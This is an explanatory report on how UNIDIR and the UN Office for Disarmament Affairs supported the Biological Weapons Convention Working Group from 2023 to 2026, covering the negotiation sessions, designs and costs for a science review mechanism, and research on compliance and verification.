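# How UNIDIR and UNODA have supported the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

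## The Working Group and the UN bodies that support it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. By October 2024, 187 countries had joined it as states parties. Since 2023, the states parties have been negotiating ways to strengthen it in the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention.

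Two parts of the United Nations support that negotiation. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a department of the UN Secretariat, houses the treaty's own secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which has a few staff in Geneva. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute that publishes research and depends on voluntary contributions.

### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

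Article I bans states parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. The other main articles, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) summarised them for a Security Council committee, oblige states to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II), not to help anyone else obtain such weapons (III) and to enforce the ban at home (IV). A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations (V) or complain to the Security Council (VI). Much of the present negotiation concerns Articles VII and X. Article VII promises assistance to a state endangered by a violation. Article X gives states parties a right to share in the peaceful uses of biology, so that the ban does not hinder medicine or industry in any country.

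Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned. One argument during the drafting was that repeating the ban might weaken the Protocol. In any case, nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. Richard Guthrie explains this in CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), one of his daily reports from the Convention's meetings.

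According to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told the Working Group on 7 December 2026 that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance. Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether states keep their obligations, though states parties have never agreed on a definition. States parties do have confidence-building measures, which are annual declarations about relevant laboratories, programmes and outbreaks, but a number of states have long held that these are no substitute for verification.

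Negotiators tried to fill the gap with a legally binding protocol in the 1990s. The talks ended in 2001 because they required consensus and the United States had said it could not accept any result (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025).

### The mandate

States parties take their main decisions at Review Conferences, which meet about every five years. The ninth, in November and December 2022, set up the Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", and to recommend them to the states parties. It gave the group seven topics:

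- international cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII;
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements.

The Conference also asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms. A science review mechanism would assess relevant developments and advise states parties on them. A cooperation mechanism would help states parties carry out Article X. The decision has two sentences on each. CBW Events reported that the drafters had removed more and more detail on science review during the last week of the Conference to reach agreement. The Working Group therefore started with very little detail on how either mechanism would work, which left plenty of room for outside research.

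Neither of the two mechanisms is likely to pass without the other, because most Western states stress the security side of the treaty, while states seeking economic development see access to peaceful biology as a main reason to take part.

The Working Group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block a decision. The Convention's rules of procedure allow votes, but states parties have never held one, and most would hesitate to start for fear of being outvoted later.

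### The sessions from 2023 to 2026

| Session | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2023 | Schedule of work |
| Second to fourth | August 2023, December 2023, August 2024 | Discussion topic by topic |
| Fifth | December 2024 | Collapse of consultations; no report |
| Sixth | 11–22 August 2025 | First collated "rolling text" |
| Seventh | 8–12 December 2025 | About half of the draft final report agreed |
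| Eighth | 9–13 February 2026 | Extra session on the draft |
| Ninth | 17–21 August 2026 | 93.5 per cent of the text agreed, formally or informally |
| Tenth | 7–11 December 2026 | Last session under the mandate |

The Review Conference had encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group's Chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, proposed that a special conference adopt the two mechanisms ahead of the other topics. On the evening of 12 December, Russia halted the closed consultations by asking how one paragraph of the 2022 decision affects the paragraphs that create the mechanisms. The Chair complained the next morning that the mechanisms would now have to wait until the group had finished everything else. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, disputed Russia's reading of the decision. The session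 closed without even a procedural report. CBW Events described its own details of that evening as sketchy because the consultations were closed.

A year later, delegates reached page 21 of a 29-page draft final report. CBW Events attributed much of the delay to repetition, and particularly to Iran, which kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. The Chair announced an extra five-day session for February 2026, with the days taken from the two weeks the group had planned for August.

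By then the drafts showed text agreed in formal session in green and text agreed informally in yellow. On the second day of the August 2026 session, the Chair reported that 90.6 per cent of the text was green. By the end, the Implementation Support Unit counted 93.5 per cent as green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These percentages are a poor guide to how close agreement was, because the Chair had begun the week by setting aside some of the hardest questions, including whether the new bodies would themselves work by consensus and what part the annual Meeting of States Parties would play. He soon also set aside sanctions and trade restrictions, which the negotiators call unilateral coercive measures. Green text is also provisional, because no state has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails.

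When the tenth session opened on 7 December 2026, the Working Group had five working days to adopt its final report. A finished report would go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Bencini had warned in August that, without agreement, the process risked "imploding" and the states parties would be back where they were in 2021.

### A secretariat and a research institute

The Sixth Review Conference created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 within UNODA's Geneva branch. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the unit gives administrative support to meetings, helps states carry out the Convention, persuades others to join, and runs the exchange of confidence-building declarations. The unit is very small. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) listed five of its staff in the conference secretariat, along with a consultant and four interns. The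 *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) again listed five, with one intern. During the Working Group's December 2025 session, an intern edited the live draft on screen, adding nested brackets as delegations amended each other's amendments.

The Unit works for all states parties, including those that accuse each other of violations, and this limits what it can write. Before the 2022 conference, the preparatory committee asked it for nine background papers. Several recorded past agreements, finances and membership. On the contested subjects (compliance, Articles VII and X, new science), the committee told the Unit to compile what states had submitted. The Unit's paper on scientific developments was therefore a collection of national contributions, and nobody had asked the Unit for its own judgement. The science review mechanism is meant to provide a body that can give one.

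Oversight of the Unit has also suffered. The annual Meetings of States Parties are supposed to consider its report and settle budgetary questions. Since 2022, Russia's objections over how observers may take part have kept those meetings from adopting rules of procedure, and without rules they can do little beyond setting dates. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but ended on the first. As a result, the states parties have not properly discussed the Unit's work at any point during the Working Group's existence.

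UNIDIR has more freedom and can publish proposals that no government has endorsed. Its reports carry a notice that the views belong to the individual authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors. However, UNIDIR depends on donors. Norway, for example, paid for the project behind Revill and Garzón Maceda (2022), *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention*, while general contributions from core funders supported the institute's basic operations.

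Norway is also a party to the negotiation, and in August 2026 it and India led the consultations on unilateral coercive measures, one of the oldest disputes about Article X. There is no sign that Norway steered the report. The report's contributors came from nine countries, including Iran, Russia and the United States, and its editors warned that several contributors fundamentally disagreed. If donors do shape UNIDIR's work, they more likely do so earlier, by influencing which subjects get a project.

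UNIDIR and UNODA are also less separate in practice than on paper. Richard Lennane, who wrote one chapter of the Article X report as a UNIDIR consultant, had been the first head of the Implementation Support Unit. The report's acknowledgements also credit two people with editing help who are listed in the 2022 conference records as the Unit's deputy chief and one of its political affairs officers. This overlap is unsurprising in such a small field, and it probably helps UNIDIR write things that diplomats can use. But it also means that UNIDIR's research is not a fully independent check on the secretariat's view of what is feasible.

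### How the work reaches delegates

Most delegates hold their posts for three or four years, so many of those now settling the final report missed the early discussions. Some delegations have only one person available most of the time, and in August 2026 small delegations complained privately that they could not follow the parallel consultations. The Unit's sponsorship programme helps in part by using voluntary contributions to pay for travel and accommodation. It brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August session with money from five governments and the European Union.

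Background papers keep a record that later meetings can use, as a small dispute at the same session shows. Earlier Review Conferences had encouraged states to report on Article X "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every other year. Delegates compared the versions in the other five official languages, all of which mean every other year, and the Unit had recorded in a 2018 paper that this was the practice.

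The Unit wrote a background paper on Article VII ahead of the August 2024 session. It set out what Review Conferences had decided, the common understandings states had reached between conferences, and the Unit's own activities. No state has ever invoked the article, so how a request for help would work in practice is still uncertain. The paper made no proposals for resolving this, but it gave those from governments a common starting point. South Africa offered guidelines and a checklist for a state making a request, Russia proposed a system of mobile biomedical laboratories, and the United States, with 11 co-sponsors, submitted a list of unanswered questions about how the process would start. France and India renewed their 2015 proposal for a database of emergency assistance.

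The BWC Implementation Support Unit already runs a similar database for Article X, which the Seventh Review Conference set up in 2011 to match requests for help to offers of help. It also helps governments draft implementing laws and prepare their confidence-building declarations through online sessions, written advice and workshops. The Unit says that the workshops and the exchange of experience within regions have considerably raised the number of declarations, but it gave no figures. UNODA also runs fellowships for young scientists, some of whom may later become delegates or advisers.

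UNIDIR works through publications and meetings. It published a study of science review in 2021 and several papers on verification. It has also convened dialogues on how science and technology could strengthen the Convention, which Lopez Conte (2026) describes in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argued for measures that cover the full range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture. The commentary came late in the drafting, twelve days before the tenth session, when more than nine-tenths of the draft was already settled.

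The Article X report came out before the Working Group existed. States had long disagreed about Article X. Some regard sanctions and refusals of export licences as contrary to it, while exporting countries want to keep control of what they sell. Revill and Garzón Maceda, the report's editors, asked contributors to concentrate on what states could do together. Amanda Moodie, a fellow at the US National Defense University who regularly sits on the US delegation, suggested a voluntary fund, modelled on practice under the landmine treaty, that would take money from private donors as well as governments. Lennane proposed a committee to find out why cooperation works badly and recommend remedies. Others wanted standardised national reports or better matching of requests with offers. The editors pointed to consultations under Article V as a partial way forward on export refusals, but conceded that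 this would probably not satisfy everyone.

Two of these ideas resemble provisions in the negotiating text. By August 2024 the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who lead consultations on a given topic, had circulated a paper with a fund for voluntary donations and a steering group to oversee it, and both were still in the draft two years later. This is weak evidence of influence, because governments had submitted their own plans in August 2023, including Pakistan, the Southeast Asian states, and the United States with several partners. India also told the ninth session that discussion of the fund had started with assessed contributions, which states must pay, and had moved to voluntary ones in the search for consensus. If that is right, the voluntary fund came more from bargaining than from any report. States still disagreed in August 2026 about who may pay into it. The United States objected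 to money from outside the states parties, and the Netherlands said that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

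## Options for a science and technology review

The science review mechanism is a better test of UNIDIR's influence than the cooperation fund, because UNIDIR published detailed designs for one in 2021, the year before the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop it. States had been proposing ways to review science since 1980, when Argentina suggested a periodic evaluation. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986. In 2016 Russia suggested a committee of 20 scientists appointed by the regional groups, while the United States and the United Kingdom preferred a body to which every state party could nominate experts. The InterAcademy Partnership (2016), a network of science academies, used the Russian and American papers as background for a meeting on science review. In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a forum of 21 members,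 seven from each regional group.

### The 2021 study and its survey

*Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) compared these proposals with what other organisations do. UNIDIR ran the project with the Implementation Support Unit and the German government, whose own proposal was among those studied. The researchers reviewed 20 advisory bodies outside the Convention, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, and went through the earlier proposals.

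The researchers also invited all 183 states then party to the Convention to answer an anonymous survey, and followed up by email and telephone. Forty-two replied: 17 from the Western Group, 7 from the Eastern European Group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. In a few governments, different departments sent conflicting answers, and the researchers had to ask for a single set.

Of the 42 respondents, 39 called a review mechanism "essential" or "important". All 41 who answered the next question wanted it to cover the risks of new science, and 37 wanted it to cover the benefits. Sixteen of the 17 Non-Aligned respondents rated international cooperation important or essential, compared with 7 of the 16 Western respondents. On membership, 23 respondents favoured limited participation and 12 favoured some form of open participation, with both the Western and Non-Aligned groups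 divided internally.

The survey was voluntary and had a 23 per cent response rate, so it cannot show how common a view is among states parties. Revill and colleagues said that their results were not statistically representative. Governments that cared about science review were probably more likely to answer, so the figure of 39 out of 42 may well overstate support. The Non-Aligned group is also by far the largest of the three, yet it returned only one more response than the Western Group.

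The survey is more useful as a record of objections, because in a negotiation that works by consensus, three doubters can matter more than 39 supporters. Those who gave the idea little importance saw no case for it until the Convention had a means of verification, or until it had an institution for Article X. Both objections are about what states should get first or in return, not about the value of scientific advice. Revill and colleagues concluded that a science mechanism was unlikely to win consensus except as part of a wider package, and the Working Group's experience has borne this out.

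### Three models

The limited model has 20 to 30 experts, nominated by states parties and chosen to represent the regions. They serve at most two three-year terms and elect a chair and two vice-chairs, each from a different regional group. The Review Conference sets their topics every five years. Between conferences, the chairs of the annual Meeting of States Parties and of the experts' meeting on science can add topics, with help from the Implementation Support Unit. The group meets in Geneva for a week of technical discussion and again for three days of drafting. It then produces a technical report, with recommendations where appropriate, and records minority views if its members cannot agree. A group of this size would not cover all the relevant science, so it would also need temporary working groups or a roster of outside experts.

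In the open-ended model, any state party can send one or two experts at its own expense. The Review Conference gives a general mandate and individual states submit questions. The chair of the Meeting of States Parties, the Unit and the group's leaders then decide which questions science can answer and write a scoping paper. The experts meet for one week a year, then write their report and any recommendations online. This model brings in more people from more fields, but many would know little about the Convention, and the membership could change every year.

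The hybrid model starts with a one-week open meeting, perhaps held alongside a scientific conference. Experts nominated by states and selected experts from outside government attend, and a rapporteur from the Unit writes a factual report. The report goes to all states parties and to a committee of 20 experts, whom the chair of the annual meeting selects from states' nominees. The committee turns the report into short briefing material, works out the implications and adds recommendations where appropriate. The committee's leaders present the result to the annual meeting. Revill and colleagues did not specify who would choose the topics, and this later became one of the harder questions in the negotiation.

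The study's cost tables come to the following annual totals:

| Item | Limited | Open-ended | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and subsistence | $166,150 | $82,400 | $155,408 |
| Meeting rooms | $6,160 | $3,850 | $6,160 |
| Translation | $44,200 | $44,200 | $49,725 |
| One full-time post in the Unit | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| **Total** | **$405,090** | **$319,030** | **$399,873** |

The staff post makes up 47 per cent of the total cost in the limited and hybrid models and 59 per cent in the open-ended one. The open-ended model looks cheapest mainly because governments pay for most of the experts, and the table includes only the 20 sponsored experts from poorer countries, at $4,120 each. If another 40 experts attended at the same cost each, their governments would spend about $165,000 more. Counting that spending would make the open-ended model the most expensive of the three.

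The hybrid table also budgets for 25 experts to attend the committee's three-day meeting, although the committee has 20 members. Correcting this at the same rate per head lowers the total by $14,630, to $385,243. The study prices a week in Geneva for the same 20 sponsored experts at $82,400 in one table and $77,400 in another, without explaining the difference. These errors are too small to change the order of the three models.

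The omission of interpretation costs matters more, because a body that works in all six UN languages needs interpreters at every meeting. Revill and colleagues estimated that many states parties would pay less than $100 a year if costs were divided like other assessed contributions. That estimate is probably still roughly right for the smallest contributors, but the mechanism that states have since negotiated is larger than any of the three options.

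### From the study to the negotiating text

The Working Group's early sessions, from 2023, discussed the role of science advice in general terms. By August 2025 the talks had produced a structure with an open Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee. CBW Events reported at the time that delegates had not yet settled how to choose the committee's members. According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), delegates received a proposal on 21 August based on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the next day the Chair showed them a diagram of the mechanism's reporting powers based on the same model.

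The chemical weapons board was an obvious model. It is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 25 members serve three-year terms and can serve a second. States nominate candidates, and the OPCW's Director-General appoints them. The Director-General usually puts questions to the board, receives its advice and passes it on to states. In 2021 each meeting cost about $45,000. The board brings in more expertise through temporary working groups and workshops with outside bodies, such as the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry.

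The chemical treaty's model is difficult to copy because the Biological Weapons Convention has no Director-General to choose the experts, set the questions and receive the answers. In practice, the states parties have to do this together, so they must negotiate decisions that one official makes under the chemical treaty.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Chair circulated in October 2025, set out the result in detail. Its structure is close to UNIDIR's hybrid, but several of the details are different:

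| Feature | UNIDIR's hybrid (2021) | Draft text (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Open body | One week a year; state nominees and selected outside experts | Four days a year; one nominee per state party |
| Author of its report | A rapporteur from the Unit | The group itself, by consensus, with minority views |
| Small committee | 20 experts; one three-day meeting | Up to 25 experts; two three-day meetings |
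| Who chooses the committee | Chair of the annual meeting | Review Conference, after consultations |
| Who sets topics | Not specified | Review Conference for broad themes; annual meeting for specific topics |
| Temporary working groups | None | Up to 15 members each |
| New staff | One | Three |

The October text was unfinished, and its annexes differ on what the three new posts would cover. One annex assigns all three to the science mechanism, while another has the same number of new posts also cover the cooperation mechanism and the Unit's other new tasks. The draft also provides for interpretation for both standing bodies, which UNIDIR's estimates left out. CBW Events put the cost of the whole package, including both mechanisms and further work on verification, at two to three times the Convention's current budget.

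In February 2026 delegates agreed on "up to 25" committee members, as CBW Events recorded, and on paying for them from assessed contributions. In August they agreed to a sentence proposed by Russia that says both bodies will meet in person in Geneva. That leaves little room for UNIDIR's suggestion to hold the open meeting alongside a scientific conference elsewhere. They also agreed on wording about the Review Group's topics and how to replace committee members who leave early.

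The resemblance to the hybrid does not show that the study shaped the text. An open body that feeds a small committee is a natural compromise between the Russian and American proposals of 2016, and the Chair had a documented model in the chemical weapons board. Neither the October 2025 draft nor CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session mention the study. A government working paper citing the study, or a delegate's statement crediting it, would be much stronger evidence.

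The study could have influenced the negotiation through people who commented on drafts and through Germany, UNIDIR's partner in the project. Two of the commenters, Daniel Feakes and Alex Lampalzer, were serving as the Working Group's Secretary and Deputy Secretary in August 2026, according to UNODA. Germany was also active in the negotiation. The study's most likely contribution was to make a combined model familiar and give officials a rough idea of its cost, but this is a guess.

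### Participation and independence

Supporters of a small body say that a stable group gets to know the Convention and can write advice that diplomats can use. Large open meetings are harder to run, and one of UNIDIR's interviewees warned that they can look political because countries "will send who they want". One argument for open meetings, made by a survey respondent, is that all states parties have the right to take part in any discussion under the Convention. Another is that 25 people cannot cover every relevant field. Scientists from poorer countries also gain contacts and knowledge by attending.

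Having two bodies gives each side something, but it raises the question of which body makes the final decisions. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, shows that delegates argued on 18 August 2026 over where the Reporting Committee's work should go. The United States proposed annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties. The United Kingdom supported this, arguing that holding five annual reports for a Review Conference would seriously undermine the advice. Russia wanted the reports to go to the Review Conference and objected to giving the annual meeting a role. Iran wanted the committee to submit its work to the open Review Group, which would decide what to recommend.

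The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise. The Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a five-year compilation. Western delegations got annual advice, and Iran got much of the hierarchy it wanted, because the advice goes out through the body in which every state can have a nominee. The compromise may make the committee weaker.

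Requiring consensus adds to this risk. The October draft requires both bodies to adopt their reports by consensus and to include minority views. In August 2025, delegates discussed what consensus would mean in this context but reached no conclusion, and a year later the Chair set the subject aside. If every member has to approve the final wording, one expert could still hold up a report by objecting to how it describes a disagreement. In UNIDIR's survey, 24 of 40 respondents supported recording minority views and 16 supported voting procedures.

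States agreed long ago that the experts should act as individuals, not as government representatives. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) went further and called for an independent subsidiary body of the Convention. Independence is harder to secure when governments nominate the members. One study of the chemical weapons board, cited by Revill and colleagues, found that some members had kept very close relationships with their national delegations. The October draft allows committee members to come from industry and from defence and military organisations. This makes sense because some of the relevant expertise is found only there, and one of UNIDIR's interviewees saw no need to exclude such people as long as nobody exerted undue influence over them.

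The draft asks members to disclose conflicts of interest and lets the mechanism's leaders dismiss someone who breaks its code of conduct. In August 2026 delegates still wanted to know what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict, and whether the nominating state would share the blame. Some feared that the rule would be ineffective without sanctions. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has served on advisory committees, replied that experts take declarations seriously because a false one can damage their reputation and future funding. His argument is convincing for a university scientist, but less so for a government scientist whose employer knows about the conflict and does not mind.

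Delegations also disagreed about whether to mention geography and gender in the membership criteria. Niger asked for a membership "reflecting equitable geographical representation" in place of a softer phrase, because it wanted actual representation and not just an effort to achieve it. Many delegations agreed, and most of those who spoke also supported a reference to gender balance. The United States opposed both references and was the only delegation to stay outside a consensus. Revill and colleagues had cited research on World Health Organization committees which found that geographical balance can reduce expertise in fields with very few specialists. Among their own respondents, 39 of 41 rated technical expertise important or essential, and 37 of 40 said the same of geographical representation.

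More research on scientific advice could not have removed every cause of delay. Russia withheld its agreement on several paragraphs, including one on a reserve list of replacement experts, until other delegations accepted a passage elsewhere in the draft. It stated no objection to the reserve list itself.

### Technical briefs, AI and the August 2026 dialogue

UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit have continued to work together on a series of Technical Briefs on emerging technologies and the Convention. Each session brings scientists and diplomats together and is meant to help the Friends of the Chair on science and technology. The series covers how artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and quantum science are changing biological research. UNIDIR describes these technologies as bringing both new scientific opportunities and complex risks that cross traditional boundaries. This description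 is a fair starting point for a general audience, but a delegate cannot learn from it which AI systems matter or how much they help someone trying to make a weapon.

AI has become a higher priority since the 2021 study, which mentioned machine learning only as one of several fields converging with biology. The Chair opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. He argued that governments' understanding could fall behind what the technology can do, and that the Working Group's work was meant to close this gap.

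On the same day, UNODA and AI Safety Asia ran a simulation called *Outbreak Unknown*. Teams of diplomats, who needed no technical background, managed a fast-moving health emergency and then discussed how AI and biotechnology affect each other and what this means for the Convention. The exercise was part of UNODA's Science for Diplomats series, which the European Union funds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had run its own Science for Diplomats events, which UNIDIR's 2021 study described as a useful way to reach delegates.

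Delegates could also get more specific information from other organisations. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, based in Geneva, scheduled a briefing for 20 August by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on the capabilities and limits of current AI systems relevant to biological risk. The next day, at a Technical Briefs session mainly about practical tools, speakers presented a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools, such as programs for designing proteins. The scale is meant to help flag dangerous capabilities early without restricting all research. At present, delegates have to gather such information from separate side events.

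The Technical Briefs session on 20 August dealt with the design of the science mechanism. Its speakers came from the chemical weapons board, the United Nations University's policy research centre and the International Science Council. Lopez Conte reports that they recommended a strictly advisory role and pointed out that members of the chemical weapons board serve in a personal capacity, with rotating terms. The lesson from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board was that advice has an impact only once somebody has translated it for diplomats, for example in short briefs and informal conversations.

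Much of this matched what delegates had already accepted. They had settled the reporting schedule the day before, and the two-body structure was at least a year old. The speakers' advice on disagreement was more timely, because the Working Group had still not decided what consensus would mean for the new mechanism when the session closed the following afternoon. In the speakers' experience, openly recording dissent in a final report was legitimate and often more useful than hiding it.

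## Research and briefings on compliance and verification

In December 2023 the Working Group spent three days on compliance and verification, which states parties had not formally discussed for about 20 years. Delegates did not agree on what either word meant. Some called compliance the goal and verification the means of reaching it. Others asked whether verification should let a state prove its own good conduct, reassure it about other states, or deter violations. Richard Guthrie described the debate as being in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" in *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023), a daily report for the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

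Compliance is hard to verify partly because living organisms multiply and die, so inspectors cannot rely on comparing the quantities of material that enter and leave a facility, as they can at nuclear and chemical plants. Article I of the treaty also allows any agent or toxin that has a peaceful purpose, in types and quantities that fit the purpose, so knowing what a laboratory holds is not enough to determine whether the treaty permits it.

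### The secretariat's history briefing

At the same session, Feakes (2023), the head of the Implementation Support Unit, gave delegates a short history of verification in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*. He began with a document from the first Review Conference in 1980, which described verification as a national matter and made each state responsible for complying and for checking its own compliance. He also quoted a British minister who told disarmament negotiators in 1969 that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological weapons. Britain's draft treaty of that year nevertheless had stronger provisions for investigating alleged use than the Convention's final text.

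Later conferences added procedures without amending the treaty. In 1980 Sweden wanted a standing consultative committee, but the conference gave each state party only the right to request a meeting of experts. The 1986 conference created the confidence-building measures. In 1991 states parties set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint.

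VEREX looked at 21 measures. Some work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images, and monitoring of scientific publications and national laws. Others, such as inspections, interviews and audits, require access to a site. The group reported in 1993 that the measures could increase confidence "to varying degrees" and that some would help strengthen the Convention. It had no mandate to decide which measures states should accept.

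That task fell to the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. The last full draft had about 1,100 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. In April 2001 the chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. Under its main provisions, states would declare relevant facilities, and a new international organisation would visit some of these facilities to check the declarations and would investigate suspected violations. After the United States rejected the text in July, the group failed to agree even on a report of its session.

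Feakes's slides give this sequence but explain little of the politics, as expected from a secretariat that serves all sides. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), two of whom had taken part in the talks, were freer to explain the politics in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*. They recalled that the US government considered the protocol ineffective and worried about biodefence secrets, while American companies worried about commercial secrets. Other major powers shared some of these concerns, and most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification". If they are right, a change in US policy alone would not have produced a strong protocol.

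### Three layers and a missing fourth

UNIDIR began publishing on compliance before the Working Group existed. In its *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), Filippa Lentzos of King's College London described the existing arrangements as having three layers.

The first is legally binding and consists of Articles IV to VII, which range from national laws to assistance for victims. By 2019 states had held only one formal consultative meeting, in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Most participants were satisfied with how the meeting went, but it reached no verdict. By then no state had asked the Security Council to investigate a complaint, and any of its five permanent members could veto an investigation of itself.

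The confidence-building measures form the second layer. They are politically binding because a Review Conference adopted them by consensus, but participation has been limited. The third layer is voluntary. France organised the first peer review of national implementation in 2013, Germany opened a military laboratory in Munich to 20 foreign experts in 2016, and Georgia arranged a similar visit in Tbilisi in 2018. Both groups of visitors reported favourably. Other governments can learn from such visits what makes one useful, but the visits provide little reassurance about states that never invite anyone.

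Verification would be the fourth layer. Lentzos suggested building it gradually from parts of the failed protocol. States could first improve consultations and declarations, then try out visits on a small scale, and write the results into a binding agreement once they trusted them. This approach avoids another all-or-nothing negotiation, but it lets a reluctant state stop at the voluntary stage.

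In 2022, Revill and his co-authors used a definition that Lennane had published in 2011 to give verification two aims: to provide more routine assurance that states are complying, and to investigate suspected violations promptly, effectively and impartially. These aims need different arrangements, because routine assurance depends on regular information from all states, while investigators need quick access to one place, probably during a political crisis.

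Revill and colleagues proposed a second VEREX to reassess the technology, clearer procedures for consultations and complaints, and a wider package with more staff, a science review mechanism and support for Article X. They also suggested that all states make a political commitment to accept an investigation if accused. States parties did not set up a second VEREX in 2022. In the December 2023 debate, many delegations praised the first one, but few wanted to repeat it in full.

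### The 2023 primer

Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, wrote an introduction to the subject for the new Working Group, with some support from the Chinese government. He offered a working definition with three elements:

- verification is a process of collecting and analysing data that all states parties have agreed;
- the data will often fall short of proof, so states will have to make a political judgement about a violation, using other information as well;
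- the process has to follow explicit obligations in the Convention.

The primer mainly covers the ban on developing, producing and stockpiling weapons, and leaves out the verification of use, national implementation and cooperation. That keeps it short, but many delegations disagree with such a narrow scope.

Revill adapted a table of indicators from a 2013 British working paper. Signs of compliance include effective national laws, open publication by biodefence laboratories and prompt answers to questions under Article V. Signs of non-compliance include secretive facilities, repeated refusals to clarify and a persistent failure to submit full declarations. Some of these signs are ambiguous. A government may miss the deadline for a declaration because it has too few staff or because it is hiding something, which is one reason why the Implementation Support Unit's training matters for compliance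 as well as for administration.

Like VEREX, Revill argued that measures work in combination, each adding detail about a state's activities. He did not expect any single indicator to be conclusive. He noted that commercial satellite images have become much sharper since the early 1990s and that open-source research and forensic methods have also improved. The argument is sound as long as the measures draw on different evidence, because three indicators that all rely on the same government's declarations provide little more evidence than one.

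Better technology would also be of limited use without agreed procedures. In the 1990s negotiators broadly accepted the need for some power to investigate, then argued at length over the rules. States would have to agree in advance on who can start an investigation, what inspectors may see and how they protect confidential information. Otherwise an accused government could avoid the findings by disputing the method.

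### What a verification body would cost

The primer compares the Convention's budget with those of treaties that have inspectors:

| Body | Annual budget | Verification work |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 2023 | $2.1 million | None |
| Body planned during the protocol talks | $30 million, or $53 million adjusted for inflation | About 100 visits and inspections |
| OPCW (chemical weapons), 2023 | $81.2 million | $32.4 million; 162 inspections |
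| International Atomic Energy Agency, 2022 | $417.1 million | $164.3 million |

The Convention's budget of $2,143,300 paid for meetings and the secretariat. The planned body would have had about 250 staff and, at today's prices, would cost about 25 times as much. Dividing its whole budget by 100 visits gives $530,000 per visit. The same calculation for the OPCW gives about $500,000, so the old estimate looks realistic for an organisation of that kind.

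The inflation-adjusted figure may still be too low for the present, because it assumes the original workload. Revill cited counts of 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of biological containment and at least 57 at the level just below it. Visiting each of those once a year would take at least 108 visits, more than the 100 planned, and would leave none for vaccine factories.

In CBW Events' *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (2025), Guthrie pointed out that doubling the money for cooperation projects should roughly double their benefits, but that spending more on verification does not increase confidence proportionally. States therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and technical studies cannot settle that question.

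### Four experts, four kinds of regime

UNIDIR next asked four specialists what verification means, what it is for and what states should verify. Their answers, published in *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024), are hard to combine. Ajey Lele works at a defence institute in India, Jeremy Littlewood is an analyst in Canada, Anastasia Malygina teaches at Saint Petersburg State University, and Matthew Shearer is at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

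| Expert | Must the rules be the same for all? | Can a state or region verify on its own? | Is verification separate from compliance assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lele | Yes, applied consistently | No, all states must agree the process | No |
| Littlewood | No, they should fit the case | Yes | No |
| Malygina | Yes, and mandatory | No, an impartial authority should do it | No |
| Shearer | Yes, through standards in a protocol | In part, by supplying evidence | Yes |

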